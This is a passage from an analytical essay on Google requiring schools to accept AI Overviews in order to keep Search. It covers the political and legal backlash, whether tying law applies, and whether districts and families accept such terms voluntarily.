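Critics replied that Google was using schools' dependence on it to spread its AI. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, wrote, "No corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children." In Los Angeles, Gonez called the terms a cynical effort to "hold school districts hostage" and argued that the timing, two months after the cities' decisions, was no coincidence. Byock of Schools Beyond Screens called Google's move bullying. In *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*, Carrillo (2026) found other parents and educators frustrated and unsure of the company's motives.

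The timing proves little, because the backlash that began in August would also explain why Google revised its controls, and turning Gemini off gave schools something they had asked for. Google's power over schools is easier to establish. Chromebooks, its low-cost laptops, made up more than half of the devices going into American classrooms by 2017. Rogelberg also quotes an internal Google presentation from November 2020 about the benefits of reaching children at school: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson said that such documents mischaracterised the company's work.

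Members of Congress have since taken up the complaint. EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026) reports that on 9 November Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, asking it to let schools turn off AI and keep Search. He also asked it to share its research on how the features affect students' mental health. CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* reports his view that the terms put schools in an "impossible position". Two days after the letter, students, teachers and parents protested outside a Google office in Chicago.

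On 1 December, nearly 40 members of Congress, led by three Democratic representatives, sent a letter asking the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google, according to Charles (2026), in *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) describes their concerns as competition law and student safety. The letter cannot compel either agency to act.

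Parents from eight states sued Google on the same day. Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they want a court to order the company to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products. Their demand is broader than the senators' or the districts' because it would also remove Gemini from schools that want it. As of early December, Google had not offered schools a version of Search without AI.

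### Whether competition law fits the complaint

The closest legal concept is tying, in which a seller with power over one product makes buyers take a second one to get it. Google's power over search is not much in doubt, since a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. It is harder to say whether AI Overviews are a separate product, and Google would call them an improvement to search.

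Courts considered a similar question after the government argued in the 1990s that Microsoft had illegally tied its web browser to Windows by building the browser into the operating system. In 2001 a federal appeals court declined to treat this as automatically illegal, because combining software can benefit users. It ordered a lower court to weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, and the government then dropped the tying claim. A court would probably have to weigh the same things in a case about Search.

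Even a successful competition case might not help students much. Competition law mainly protects rivals and the customers who benefit from them, so the natural complaint is that companies selling other AI tutors lose access to classrooms. A court could fix that by letting schools replace Google's AI with a competitor's. This wouldn't help a district that wants its students to do their own reading unless the court also required a version without generated answers.

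The teachers' union's privacy standard would not fill the gap even if Google signed it, because it excludes general-purpose search products.

### Whether a school's agreement is voluntary

Suppose Dani's district, which has paused AI, turns on Search in January because its students can't research their projects without it. The district has agreed to AI Overviews in the sense that an administrator changed a setting. Whether it agreed voluntarily depends on what we compare its situation with.

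The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that a threat makes someone's situation worse than it would be in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes it better. Schools have had Google Search without generated answers for most of the past two decades. If that is the normal course of events, Google is threatening to take it away. Google can answer that nobody is entitled to a free service in its old form, and that it is offering schools a newer product they can decline. Phillips said in a briefing that schools which simply want AI off "have the choice to not have Search on at all".

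The terms can reasonably be described as either a threat or an offer, so those labels can't settle the argument. Under a more useful test proposed by the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Applying this test means looking at what a school could do if it refused the terms.

Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, points out that schools can still do internet research without Google, but that a district must check any other search engine's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with its systems. DuckDuckGo, for example, lets users turn off its AI answers. A large district like Los Angeles can do these checks, and it has already found an app that removes AI Overviews. A rural district with only one technician may have to accept Google's terms because it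 has no time to check the alternatives. By Olsaretti's test, accepting the same terms could be voluntary for the large district but not for the rural one.

Schools also become dependent on a company through decisions that each made sense at the time. Chromebooks were cheap and Classroom was convenient, but teachers' materials, students' accounts and everyone's habits are now tied to one company's system, and leaving gets harder every year. A district has the most power to set terms before it signs, when it could ask for a clause requiring the company to keep new AI features separate. Failing that, it could ask for a full school year's notice, rather than the roughly two months Google gave, before the company combines them with something the school already uses.

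Schools can regain some power by refusing together. New York and Los Angeles teach roughly 1.3 million of the country's 49 million public school students, less than 3%, and Google could lose both without much effect on its business. But it turned Gemini off by default within three months of a national backlash, so it does respond when many schools and parents object at once. A small district can benefit from such a concession without bargaining for it, but if most districts wait for others to refuse, none will get Search without AI.

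### A district's position and a family's

The districts' complaint against Google closely resembles some parents' complaint against districts. Parents in Lower Merion say they must accept devices they object to for their children to get the public education they need. Gonez says a vendor should not be able to override a district's decision to protect its students, and those parents could make the same argument against a school board that repealed their right to opt out.

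A family has far less power to refuse a district's terms than a district has to refuse Google's. The district can change its search engine, ask a senator for help, and speak for hundreds of thousands of students, while the family would have to move, pay for a private school or teach the child at home. The district also knows about Google's change before it happens. Parents in Los Angeles learned of the AI block after the software was running, and families in the district's earlier chatbot pilot heard little about privacy until the chatbot company had collapsed.

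A school has a better claim than a company to decide for people, because voters choose its board or its mayor and it has a legal duty to teach every child. That claim is strongest when the school is choosing how to teach and weakest when it adds something that teaching does not require, such as keeping children's voices to train a product. Parents can fairly judge what a school asks of them by whether the lesson could go ahead without it.

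COPPA similarly bars companies from collecting more data than an activity needs, but no equivalent rule limits which features children can be required to use. Google is allowed to make children accept generated answers in order to use Search, and American privacy law does not stop a school from setting homework that only an AI tutor can mark.

District bans also give no say to families who want AI, but those with a device at home can usually find a chatbot elsewhere. Families who don't want AI can't easily avoid a tool the school requires, and they can't undo what it has recorded. This is a reason to prefer a pause to a mandate while the evidence is thin, though schools should still provide good teaching for students who have no other help.

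A district that asks Google for Search without AI could also separate AI from its own lessons. If parents refuse an AI tutor, the district could give their child the same lesson without it, roughly as Carnegie Learning did with its maths tutor. Yair Lev's son, in Lower Merion, needed only paper and a teacher willing to choose hard problems.
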